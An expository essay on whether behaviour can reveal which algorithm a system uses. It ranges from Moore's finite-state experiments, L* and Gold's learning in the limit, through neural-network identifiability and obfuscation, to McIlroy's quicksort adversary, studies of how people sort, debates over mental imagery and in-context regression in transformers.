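Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in some other one. For example, if a box has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp, then after 1,000 presses it might still contain a machine whose lamp will stop working at press 1,001.

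A machine like that needs many states to count button presses, so an experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can rule it out. If two machines have at most *n* states each and ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 inputs. One can prove this by sorting the states of both machines into groups, starting with one group for each output. A group splits if the same button takes two of its states to different groups. Each round of splitting corresponds to one more button press, and the process ends when a round adds no new group. There are at most 2*n* states and at least two groups at the start (with only one, the lamp would never change), so at most 2*n* − 2 rounds can add a group.

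If the box has at most four states, six presses are therefore enough. The experimenter can try all 64 sequences of six presses, resetting the box before each one, and write down what the lamp does after each press. The results determine how the box will respond to a sequence of any length.

They still don't determine which machine is in the box. Suppose the lamp is on whenever *b* has been pressed an odd number of times, and *a* has no effect. A parity machine can do this with two states, "even" and "odd". A counter can do it with four states, cycling through 0, 1, 2 and 3 with each press of *b*, with the lamp on in states 1 and 3.

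| Presses of *b* so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | off | on | off | on | off | on |

No sequence of inputs can distinguish these two machines, because a number is odd exactly when its remainder after division by 4 is odd. The limit of four states doesn't rule out either one, since both are within it.

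Moore also showed that, under stronger assumptions, a finite experiment can identify a machine apart from the names of its states. The experimenter must know how many states the machine has, every state must be reachable from every other, and every two states must produce different outputs for some sequence of inputs. The result does not apply to the counter, which fails the last requirement because its lamp behaves the same way starting from state 0 as from state 2.

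### How L* learns the smallest machine

Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical, because each extra press doubles the number of sequences. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner needs far fewer trials if it can ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses a sequence of presses and finds out whether the lamp is on at the end. Anyone with the box and a way of resetting it can do this. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine. A teacher either confirms that the machine always agrees with the box or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which they differ.

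The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version of Angluin's algorithm, called L*, that keeps two lists. The *access words* are sequences that lead to the states found so far. The *test words* are sequences to try from each state to see how the lamp responds. On a box whose lamp shows parity, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Both lists start with only the empty sequence, meaning no presses at all. The lamp is off.
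2. The learner tries each button. After *a* the lamp is off, as it was at the start. After *b* it is on, so *b* must lead to a new state, and the learner adds *b* to the access words.
3. The learner tries each button again from there. After *ba* the lamp is on, as it was after *b*. After *bb* it is off, as it was at the start.
4. Every press now leads to a state that is already on the list, so the learner can propose a machine with two states, in which *b* switches between them and *a* does nothing.
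5. The teacher confirms that this machine is correct.

The learner has made five membership queries and one equivalence query. The answers would be the same whether the box contained the parity machine or the counter, and each step of L* depends only on the answers so far, so L* produces the two-state machine in both cases.

L* never produces a machine with more states than the smallest one needs. It adds an access word only if test words separate that word from all the others. If two sequences put a machine in the same state, no test can separate them, so the list of access words can't be longer than the number of states in any machine with the right behaviour. In the counter, the empty sequence and *bb* lead to states 0 and 2, but the lamp responds identically from then on, so L* treats the two states as one.

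L* does recover all four states if someone rewires the lamp to come on only in state 3, which is the worked example in the lecture notes. The lamp is off at the start, after *a* and after *b*, so the learner first proposes a one-state machine whose lamp is always off. The teacher returns the counterexample *bbb*. To find the mistake, the learner replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the access word for the state which that beginning reaches in the proposed machine. Here it replaces the first *b* with the empty sequence, which leaves *bb*, and the lamp is off after *bb* but on after *bbb*. So *b* and the empty sequence must lead to different states, and *bb* becomes a test word that separates them.

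The second proposal has two states, but its lamp is still always off, so *bbb* is a counterexample again. This time the learner adds *bb* as an access word and *b* as a test word. It then finds that *bbb* turns the lamp on, unlike any access word so far, and adds *bbb* as the fourth. The teacher accepts the next proposal. Both counters go through the same four states in the same order, but only the second counter's lamp behaviour distinguishes all four.

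For a smallest machine with *m* states, *k* buttons and counterexamples of at most *n* presses, L* needs at most *m* equivalence queries and about

$$m^2(1+k) + m \log_2 n$$

membership queries. The logarithm comes from searching each counterexample by halves. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives a version closer to Angluin's original, which keeps the answers in a table. It adds a test word whenever two access words have had the same results so far but would differ after one more press.

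The equivalence query is unrealistic because someone who has only the box can make only membership queries. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of those can confirm that a proposed machine is right for all sequences. One substitute is to test the machine on random sequences. A machine that is wrong on at least 1 per cent of them would pass 300 independent tests less than one time in 20, though rarer errors could still go undetected.

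The other kinds of query in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) wouldn't separate the parity machine from the counter, because they too concern only which sequences turn the lamp on, and these are the same for both machines. In a subset query, for example, the learner asks whether all the sequences in some set turn the lamp on.

### Learning from examples

Engineers usually train networks on examples without letting the network choose its own queries. E. Mark Gold studied learning from an endless stream of examples in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). After each example, the learner guesses the target. It identifies the target *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point, and often it can't, because the next example might always force another change.

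The learner can list all possible machines and always guess the first one that fits the examples so far. If every possible example eventually appears, each wrong machine listed before the first correct one will fail on some example, so the learner will reach the correct machine and keep guessing it. If the learner sees only sequences that turn the lamp on, however, it may guess a machine whose lamp comes on too often, and no example will contradict that guess. Gold showed that a learner can identify all finite-state machines from examples of sequences that turn the lamp on and sequences that don't, but not from the first kind alone.

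The method also works for sorting if every program on the list is certain to finish, for example because the number of rounds in each loop is fixed in advance. Each example pairs an unsorted sequence with its sorted version, and the learner eventually settles on the first program on the list that sorts. If an insertion sort comes before every merge sort on the list, the learner will never guess merge sort, even if a merge sort produced all the examples, and the reverse holds if a merge sort comes before every insertion sort.

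A common choice is to try small machines or short programs first. The lecture notes for *CS 4510*, a course on automata, use this method to find the smallest machine that fits a set of examples, and note that it may take exponential time. There are about 10<sup>23</sup> ways to build a machine with ten states, two buttons and a lamp. For a machine of that size, L* needs roughly 300 membership queries, plus a few dozen to deal with counterexamples. It needs so few because it chooses its queries. When the examples are fixed, finding the smallest machine that fits them is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

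The preference for short programs is an extra assumption, as one can see from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the observed pairs and $A$ and $B$ two programs that reproduce them perfectly. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

because both programs give the data probability 1. Suppose that the observer gives each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. If $B$ is ten bits longer than $A$, then $A$ is 1,024 times as probable before the observer has seen any data, and still 1,024 times as probable after a million sorted lists.

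There are good reasons to prefer simple theories when the theories make different predictions, but those reasons carry less weight when two programs always give the same outputs and the question is which one somebody installed. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Merge sort, for example, is very short in a language with a built-in command for merging two lists. And programmers often choose a sort for its speed. An observer who always guessed the shortest program would be wrong about Python's built-in sort, which combines merging and insertion and takes up hundreds of lines of code, while selection sort needs only a handful.

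For a trained network, a preference for short procedures would be accurate only if training itself favoured them, which is a matter for experiments.

### Networks whose function fixes their weights

Some neural networks look like an exception to all this, because their function determines their weights almost completely. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single output:

$$f(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \tanh(a_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

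Each unit multiplies the inputs $x$ by its incoming weights $a_i$, adds a number $b_i$ called the bias, and applies tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The network then multiplies each unit's result by its outgoing weight $c_i$ and adds up the products.

Reordering the hidden units never changes the output. Neither does flipping the signs of all the weights attached to a unit, including its bias, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). For example, 2 tanh(3*x* + 1) is the same function as −2 tanh(−3*x* − 1). There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ units and $2^n$ ways to choose their signs, so at least $2^n \times n!$ settings of the weights give the same function, which is 48 for three units.

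Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden units and reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias of some units. Each outgoing weight must be nonzero, each hidden unit must respond to the input, and no two units may have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same ones with all signs reversed. A network that breaks any of these conditions could compute the same function with fewer hidden units, so the conditions amount to requiring that the network have as few hidden units as its function allows.

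A network with one input and one unit illustrates how a function can reveal its weights. The function 2 tanh(3*x* + 1) has the form *c* tanh(*ax* + *b*). If *x* may be complex, the function becomes infinite at a series of points on a vertical line in the complex plane. The line crosses the real axis at −*b*/*a* = −1/3, and the points are π/3 apart, which gives the size of *a*. How steeply the function rises near these points gives *c*/*a*, which is 2/3. Flipping the signs of *a*, *b* and *c* together leaves all these quantities unchanged, so they don't determine which set of signs the network uses.

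Charles Fefferman used the geometry of such points to prove a similar result for tanh networks with any number of layers. Vlačić and Bölcskei explain in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019) that the function then determines even the number of layers and their sizes. Fefferman assumed that all weights and biases are non-zero, that no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios between weights are not simple fractions. Weights and biases chosen at random from a continuous range satisfy these conditions with probability 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei object that networks used in practice often violate them, since many have missing connections or biases of zero.

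They look for weaker conditions. Every result of this kind has to assume that the network has no clones, which are units in the same layer with identical incoming weights and biases. If two clones have outgoing weights 2 and 3, changing these to 1 and 4 doesn't affect the output. Vlačić and Bölcskei construct alternatives to functions like tanh for which the absence of clones is enough. These alternatives can be arbitrarily close to tanh and many other common choices, but the proof doesn't cover tanh itself.

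Their example of the clipped ReLU shows how delicate such results are. This function, here written ρ, leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything lower into 0, and turns anything higher into 1. For every real number *x*,

$$\rho(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2x-1) = 0$$

The three units in this formula aren't clones, yet they always cancel out. Vlačić and Bölcskei use the formula to build infinitely many different networks without clones whose output is always zero. But with another activation function, which differs from the clipped ReLU by less than a billionth everywhere, if a network has no clones, its outputs do determine the network. Whether the weights are identifiable can therefore depend on differences in the activation function that are too small to measure.

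Ordinary ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave all others unchanged, have a further symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so infinitely many settings give the same function. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed in 2020 that in networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, some settings allow only reordering and rescaling as changes that preserve the function. Other settings in the same networks allow more. Also in 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording recovered the weights of some ReLU networks by choosing inputs and locating the bends in the output. Their method requires freely chosen real-valued inputs and precise outputs.

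An observer can't use the uniqueness theorems to work out which algorithm a network uses to sort lists, because they require the exact output for every real-valued input, and training and testing provide only a finite number of examples. A tanh network with one input and three hidden units has ten adjustable numbers, and nine input-output pairs would normally leave a range of settings that fit. Even a complete table for whole numbers from 0 to 99 would omit the inputs between them.

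Sussmann's theorem also assumes that the observer knows the type of network. A transformer, a tanh network and an ordinary program can all give the same answers on a finite domain, and a recurrent network, which reuses its layers in a loop, can behave identically to a feed-forward one. Finally, engineers usually train networks with more units than the task requires. If a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. When the theorems apply, it is because they cover only a narrow family of networks in which essentially one network computes each function.

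### Disguised code

An observer who can read a program's code may learn more than one who sees only its outputs, and cryptographers have studied how far a programmer could prevent this. The strongest goal would be a method that disguises any program so well that reading its code is no more useful than running it and seeing its outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. They constructed functions for which an observer can learn something from any code that no one could efficiently learn from the outputs.

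They also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator $O$ is a randomised procedure that rewrites a program without changing its function. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are two programs of the same size that compute the same function. (The programs here are circuits, which take inputs of a fixed length.) An observer receives either $O(A)$ or $O(B)$ and runs some efficient test $T$, which outputs 1 for "it was *A*" and 0 otherwise. The obfuscator is secure if for every such test

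$$\left|\Pr[T(O(A)) = 1] - \Pr[T(O(B)) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here λ is a setting that makes the code more secure but larger, and ε(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ. Suppose *A* sorts 16 numbers by insertion and *B* sorts them by merging, with the shorter program padded to the size of the longer one. Then no efficient test on the disguised code can tell which program it came from noticeably better than guessing.

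For finite-state machines this is easy. Replacing a machine with the smallest equivalent one turns both the parity machine and the four-state counter into the same two-state machine, so you can't tell from the result which one you started with. The same method would work for circuits if there were a fast way to find the smallest equivalent circuit, but nobody knows one.

Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator for circuits, assuming that no efficient algorithm can solve any of four mathematical problems. One of these is solving systems of linear equations with small random errors added. Cryptographers had studied the problems before and generally believe they are hard, but no one has proved it. The construction is also far too slow for everyday software.

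If the assumptions hold, no efficient method can identify the original algorithm from the code in every case. The hard cases are programs that someone has deliberately obfuscated, using secret random choices, to hide the original algorithm. Ordinary training has no such step, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a trained network's weights to hide its algorithm in this way. The network may still be hard to understand because it has billions of weights or mixes several procedures.

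## Telling algorithms apart from outside by comparisons, running time and errors

If two programs give the same answers throughout the tested domain, an observer can't tell them apart by those answers alone, but can often try inputs outside the domain, see which items each program compares, or time them. The mistakes people and neural networks make can also help identify the procedure they use, because different procedures tend to produce different mistakes.

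### Tied records

Sorting programs usually handle records rather than bare numbers. For example, a program might sort the records 2a, 2b and 1c by number, with the letters serving only as labels. As with the playing cards earlier, selection sort reverses the tied records and returns 1c, 2b, 2a, while insertion sort keeps their order and returns 1c, 2a, 2b. Without the labels, both return 1, 2, 2. Adding labels widens the domain, as allowing longer lists would.

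Records like these test whether a sort is stable, and how an unstable sort rearranges ties can narrow the choice of algorithm further. Given the tied items 2a, 2b, 2c, selection sort never finds a smaller item, so it leaves the list unchanged. A standard heap sort returns 2b, 2c, 2a, because it keeps moving the item at the top of its tree to the end of the list even when all the items are tied.

An unstable result is better evidence than a stable one. If the program outputs 2b before 2a, it isn't an ordinary insertion sort. But if it keeps ties in their original order, it could still be a selection sort, because a programmer can make any comparison sort stable by numbering the records beforehand and breaking ties by number.

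### An adversary for quicksort

The C programming language's standard sorting function, qsort, works on any kind of item because the caller also supplies a short routine that compares two items and returns which comes first. Since qsort gets all its information about the items from this routine, whoever writes it can record every comparison and can also make up the answers.

McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, used this to make quicksort as slow as possible, by having almost every item land on the same side of each pivot. McIlroy's routine starts with every item as "gas", meaning that its value is undecided. When qsort compares two gas items, the routine turns one of them "solid" by giving it a fixed value, higher than any fixed so far. Gas items always count as larger than solid ones, so the answers never contradict each other.

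The routine tries to fix the pivot early, because then all the remaining gas items count as larger than the pivot and land on the same side. Its guess for the pivot is the gas item that most recently came through a comparison without being fixed. This is a good guess because quicksort compares the pivot with one item after another.

The table follows the published code on four items, *A* to *D*, with a quicksort that uses the first item as its pivot.

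| Comparison | What the routine fixes | Smaller item |
|---|---|---|
| *B* with *A* | *A* = 0 | *A* |
| *C* with *A* | Nothing | *A* |
| *D* with *A* | Nothing | *A* |
| *C* with *B* | *B* = 1 | *B* |
| *D* with *B* | Nothing | *B* |
| *D* with *C* | *D* = 2 | *D* |

The last gas item, *C*, gets the value 3, so the list turns out to have been 0, 1, 3, 2. Quicksort has compared every pair. If the first pivot had been the second-smallest item, four comparisons would have been enough.

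Insertion sort makes the fewest possible comparisons against the adversary. It compares *B* with *A*, *C* with *B* and *D* with *C*, and each time the routine fixes the earlier item. The list turns out to have been in order from the start, so insertion sort finishes after three comparisons. McIlroy reports that, for any number of items *n*, the adversary forces insertion sort to make only *n* − 1 comparisons.

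A test file in the OpenBSD operating system, OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, records how many comparisons several sorts made against this adversary on 4,096 items.

| Sort | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with a random pivot | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heap sort | 48,233 |

Introsort starts as quicksort and switches to heap sort if too many partitions in a row are lopsided. On 4,096 items in random order, quicksort with random pivots makes about 56,500 comparisons on average, and the adversary multiplies that number by about 150. Random pivots don't protect quicksort, because the adversary sets the data values after quicksort has chosen its pivot.

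A total of about 8.4 million comparisons does not prove that the program is quicksort, because selection sort makes 8,386,560 on any list of 4,096 items, within 0.03 per cent of the quicksort figure. A second test on a randomly ordered list would distinguish them, because selection sort would make the same number of comparisons as before and quicksort would make far fewer.

The total also contains some information about how a quicksort chooses its pivot. Suppose each round of partitioning removes *k* items from the part that still needs sorting. The rounds then take roughly *n*, *n* − *k*, *n* − 2*k* and so on comparisons, which add up to about

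$$\frac{n^2}{2k}.$$

The random-pivot figure is almost exactly half of 4,096², so *k* is 1. McIlroy measured 0.25*n*² for the qsort in Digital Unix, which fits *k* = 2, and 0.088*n*² for a version by Jon Bentley that examines more items before choosing a pivot and loses about six a round. McIlroy also measured 0.097*n*² for a Windows version whose pivot rule he lists as unknown. By the formula, that version loses about five items a round, which suggests that it also examines several items but doesn't show which ones.

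Different pivot rules can also produce the same total. Digital's qsort used the middle item of the list as its pivot and the Irix operating system's qsort used the median of three items, but the total was 0.25*n*² for both. The routine happened to fix two items per round with Digital's version, and it also fixed two with the Irix version, both during the search for the median.

An observer who can't supply the comparison routine can still time the sort. The time for a single list depends on the computer, but how the time grows with the list's length depends much less on it. McIlroy confirmed the slow behaviour by checking that doubling the number of items multiplied the number of comparisons by more than 3.99. For a fast sort such as heap sort, the factor is a little over two. The observer can also save the adversary's finished list and time the quicksort on it later, provided the quicksort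 chooses the same pivots every time.

A low total is less informative than a high one. It shows that the adversary failed, but the adversary is built for programs that meet certain conditions, such as choosing each pivot with a small, limited number of comparisons and then comparing every item with that pivot in one uninterrupted run. Heap sort, merge sort and introsort all avoid the highest totals. A standard merge sort makes at most 45,057 comparisons for 4,096 items, close to the figure for heap sort.

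A function's name doesn't reliably identify its algorithm either. According to research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008), the GNU C library's qsort used merge sort whenever the library estimated that the computer had enough free memory. A test on an idle machine would have correctly identified merge sort, but that result would have been wrong for the same function on a machine short of memory.

### How people sort

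An observer can learn more about an algorithm from the order of its comparisons than from their number. Psychologists have used this order to find out how people sort when nobody has taught them a method.

In an experiment by Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), described in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, 3,450 people had to put six images into a hidden, arbitrary order. They chose two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. People earned more for using fewer comparisons. The participants formed 20 populations of 12 generations each. The first generation worked alone, and later generations could learn from the one before. Learners could see how well each potential teacher had scored in only half of the populations.

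Thompson and colleagues used recurrent neural networks to analyse the sequences of comparisons and identified eight classes of algorithm. Two were much more common than the rest. One was selection sort, in a version that always makes the same 15 comparisons: position 1 with each of positions 2 to 6, then position 2 with each of positions 3 to 6, and so on. Because every out-of-order pair swaps immediately, this version is a sorting network, with three more comparators than the minimum of 12 for six items.

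The other was *gnome sort*. People who used it compared neighbours in a sweep until a pair did not need swapping, then went back to where the sweep had started and moved on from there. Each comparison depends on earlier results, and six items already in order take only five comparisons. By this description, gnome sort makes the same comparisons as insertion sort does in the example with 7, 2, 9, 4. Thompson and colleagues use the name "insertion sort" for a version with a fixed sequence of comparisons, so the label is a matter of convention here. On six items in random order, gnome sort takes about 11 comparisons on average, compared with 15 for their selection sort.

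The researchers could identify the method used by 66 (44 per cent) of the 150 participants who worked alone. Of these 66, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. The other 84 participants may have had no consistent method, or one outside the eight classes. Even for the 66, the record contains only the comparisons. Two people with the same sequence may have remembered their place in different ways, for instance by counting positions or by watching a particular image.

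A single trial can also be ambiguous. If the images start in the right order, a person using gnome sort compares each image with its right-hand neighbour and then stops, and so does a person making one pass of bubble sort. To tell the two algorithms apart, the researcher needs a list that is out of order.

Which method spread depended on whether people could see scores. When they couldn't, selection sort was the most common method in nine of the ten populations by the last four generations. Its fixed sequence is easier to describe and copy. When they could, gnome sort dominated eight of the ten. Gnome sort is harder to learn, but people who could pick a high-scoring teacher came across it more often.

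In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025) gave a similar task to 123 children aged four to nine. The children had to sort six cartoon bunnies by height while the bunnies were hidden behind a wall. They could choose two bunnies at a time, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order. All the children could sort the bunnies when they were visible. With the wall in place, they got the order right in about 39 per cent of trials, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance.

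Children often repeated comparisons or wandered off halfway through, so Yang and colleagues looked for a short characteristic pattern anywhere in the trial rather than a complete run of an algorithm. For selection sort, five matching comparisons were enough. They found a pattern in 230 of 667 trials. Of these, 110 contained the selection-sort pattern and 141 the pattern for *shaker sort*, including 21 that contained both. Shaker sort sweeps through neighbouring pairs from left to right and then back again. Random choices would produce the selection-sort pattern in only about 0.003 per cent of trials and the shaker-sort pattern in 0.13 per cent. The share of trials with a pattern rose from about 3 per cent among four-year-olds to 54 per cent among nine-year-olds.

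This method can detect an algorithm even when the answer is wrong. A child who starts a selection sort and then slips, or who stops after one pass of shaker sort, may leave the bunnies in the wrong order, and a researcher who looked only at the final order would count the trial as a failure. But a looser test gives weaker evidence, because a child whose trial contains five comparisons from selection sort may have done something else for the rest of the trial. The search also covered only two algorithms. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the unclassified children may have been using gnome sort, which is harder to detect in short and irregular sequences.

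### Anderson's argument about mental images

In most psychological experiments, researchers can observe only the question, the answer and the time in between, not the mental steps that produce the answer. In the 1970s psychologists argued over whether such data could show how the mind stores what people see. One side held that a mental image is like a picture, an array of points laid out in space. The other held that the mind stores abstract statements, such as "the knight is next to the king", and uses the same format for what people see and what they read.

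Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle which representation the mind uses. A representation produces behaviour only together with a process that works on it, so an experiment always tests both. A theory with the wrong representation can still fit the behaviour if its process is changed to compensate.

The proof is short. Let a system encode a stimulus $S$ with a process $E$, transform the result with a process $T$, and turn it into a response with a process $D$. Suppose that a function $f$ translates each internal representation into a different format without losing any distinctions, so that $f^{-1}$ can translate it back. A second system can then use the processes

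$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}.$$

Its response to $S$ is

$$D^*T^*E^*(S) = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE(S) = DTE(S),$$

the same as that of the first system, because each translation cancels the one before it. If the first system takes several steps, the second takes one for each of them. Its response times will also match if it can carry out each step in the same time as the first, translation included. Anderson conceded that this might require faster operations, but said that too little was known about the brain to rule them out.

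Anderson's example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid a little at a time until it is upright. In the rival theory, the mind stores a description of the letter's lines and a number for the direction of its axis, and changes that number a little at a time. Both theories predict that people will take longer the further the letter is from upright. Anderson thought it was no more arbitrary to assume small changes to a number than small rotations of a picture.

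The proof covers a change of representation that keeps the steps in the same order. If we apply it to a selection sort on decimal numbers, with $f$ as the translation into binary, we get a selection sort on binary numbers, not an insertion sort. Anderson was sympathetic to the view that the difference between two systems becomes almost meaningless when their operations correspond one to one. Someone who cares about the sequence of steps could accept the proof and still expect behaviour to reveal that sequence.

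Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. If one format drops information that the other keeps, no such function exists, and the two systems may behave differently. He argued that differences in representation can change the quality of performance, and that this appears to be true of picture-like representations.

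Anderson thought some theories were better than others. Many predict the wrong behaviour, and an experiment that refutes one also refutes any theory that predicts the same behaviour. He also suggested judging theories by efficiency. Suppose that people match simple and complicated pictures equally fast, but take longer over complicated verbal descriptions. A theory with a single format could reproduce this only by assuming that the mind deliberately works more slowly on words than it needs to, which he considered absurdly inefficient. He thought such evidence might show that the mind uses two formats, but not what they are.

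### Response times and errors

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted more from a theory than correct predictions. He distinguished *weak equivalence*, another name for functional equivalence, from *strong equivalence*, which also requires the same algorithm and the same *architecture*, or set of built-in operations. According to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, he thought three kinds of evidence could support a claim of strong equivalence: which problems take longer or are harder, what errors occur, and what intermediate states the system passes through.

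Saul Sternberg's memory experiments in the 1960s used response times to tell two algorithms apart. A person memorised a short list and then said whether a test item was on it. One possible algorithm checks the whole list before answering, and another stops as soon as it finds a match. Both give the same answers. Suppose each check takes 40 milliseconds and the list grows from two items to six. If the item isn't on the list, both algorithms take 160 milliseconds longer. If it is, the first still takes 160 milliseconds longer, but the second takes only 80 longer on average, because it stops about halfway through. Sternberg found that "yes" and "no" answers slowed down at the same rate as the list grew, and concluded that people check the whole list.

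The times rule out the simple version of the second algorithm, but other algorithms also fit them. For example, a person might check all the items at once, dividing a fixed mental capacity among them. With three times as many items, each check would take three times as long, so the total time would rise in the same straight line. Anderson cited James Townsend's work on this problem when he listed serial and parallel processing among the issues that behaviour might never settle.

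Running times are more useful if one knows something about how long each step takes. When a clerk sorts crates, only the swaps take much time. On four crates in reverse order, insertion sort needs six swaps and selection sort needs two. If the clerk using insertion sort swaps three times as fast, both clerks finish together. But when only the first two crates are out of order, each method needs one swap, and the faster clerk finishes first. To match the other clerk on both lists, he would have to swap more slowly on the second. Anderson's mimicry depends on this kind of freedom to vary an operation's time from list to list, which is ruled out in a theory that specifies how long each operation takes and keeps that time the same for every list.

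Errors can help in a similar way. If we stop selection sort on 7, 2, 9, 4 after two passes, the list reads 2, 4, 9, 7, with the two smallest numbers in their final places. If we stop insertion sort after it has sorted the first three numbers, the list reads 2, 7, 9, 4, and the 4 hasn't moved. In psychology, R. Conrad found in 1964 that people trying to remember letters for a short time mixed up those that sound alike, even when they had read the letters. This suggests that they were storing sounds rather than shapes.

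A regular pattern in the times may come from what people know rather than from how their minds work. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), gives the example of an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses. A certain single pulse nearly always follows a certain double pulse, but the order is reversed after a particular longer sequence. An engineer could model this behaviour perfectly and learn almost nothing about the box, which is sending English words in Morse code. The single pulse is *e*, the double pulse is *i*, the longer sequence is *c*, and their order follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

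Pylyshyn applied the same test to a well-known result on mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had asked people to memorise a map, picture it and shift their attention from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, and many psychologists concluded that mental images have something like real distances. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine instead that a light went off at one landmark and came on at another. This time, response time was unrelated to distance. In Kosslyn's experiment, people might therefore have taken longer because they knew how long it takes to move across a map and used that knowledge because the task called for it.

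Another of his examples is a calculator that may be unusually fast at finding the logarithm of 1. The speed comes from its method, perhaps from storing the answer in advance, but the calculator would print the same logarithm either way. Timing can reveal such a shortcut, but only to someone who knows roughly how long the calculation should take without it.

Some philosophers doubt that behaviour alone can ever identify an algorithm. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that we can't use evidence such as processing times and verbal reports to choose between rival computational models unless types of states in the models correspond to types of brain states. Research on mental procedures would then have to be done together with research on the brain. For artificial networks, He and colleagues take the more moderate view that careful study of behaviour can provide hints about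 the algorithm.

### Regression inside a prompt

Researchers have looked for such hints in transformers that learn a rule from examples in their input. In one standard task, each prompt contains several pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, such as *y* = 2*x*, perhaps with some random error. The prompt ends with a new *x*, and the transformer has to predict its *y*. Every prompt uses a different rule, so the transformer can't store one during training and has to work out each rule from the examples, with its weights unchanged. This is called *in-context learning*.

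*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that researchers like this task because statisticians already know what good answers look like. If there is no random error, *least squares* recovers the rule from enough examples. If the rules and the errors both come from bell-shaped distributions, *ridge regression*, which pulls the estimate towards zero, gives the best prediction. *Gradient descent* starts with a guess and improves it in small steps, as training does with a network's weights.

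For a rule of the form *y* = *wx*, ridge regression estimates

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. Least squares is the same formula with λ = 0. A single step of gradient descent from *w* = 0 gives $w = \eta \sum x_i y_i$, where η is the size of the step. The table shows the predictions for *x* = 3 when λ is 1 and η is 1/6.

| Examples in the prompt | Least squares | Ridge regression | One gradient step |
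|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 2) and (3, 6) | 6 | 5.45 | 10 |

Ridge regression and the gradient step agree exactly on the first prompt but differ on the second. They agree on every prompt in which the squares of the *x* values add up to 5, so a researcher who tested only such prompts could not tell them apart.

Gradient descent is a procedure, while least squares and ridge regression specify which answer to give and can be computed in several ways. After many steps, gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer, 6, on both prompts. A transformer whose predictions match least squares might therefore be using a direct formula or a long series of gradient steps.

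Early experiments compared transformers' predictions with those of known algorithms. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers with one layer behaved much like a single step of gradient descent, while larger ones came closer to ridge regression or least squares. That same year, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the weights of one simplified attention layer so that it performs a step of gradient descent exactly. In 2023, Deqing Fu and colleagues argued that deeper transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer for ordinary gradient descent, and that their progress looks more like Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps.

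The construction works because attention multiplies inputs together and adds up the results, which is all that $\sum x_i y_i$ requires. The formula for ridge regression also needs a division, which attention doesn't provide directly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that gradient descent avoids the division by repeatedly multiplying and adding. Akyürek and colleagues found a way to do the division with *layer normalization*, a standard part of transformers that rescales the numbers at each position.

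These constructions prove that a transformer can carry out a procedure, but not that training produces it. For example, *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that simplified transformers with suitably restricted weights perform *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales each step. This leaves open whether training gives a standard transformer similar weights.

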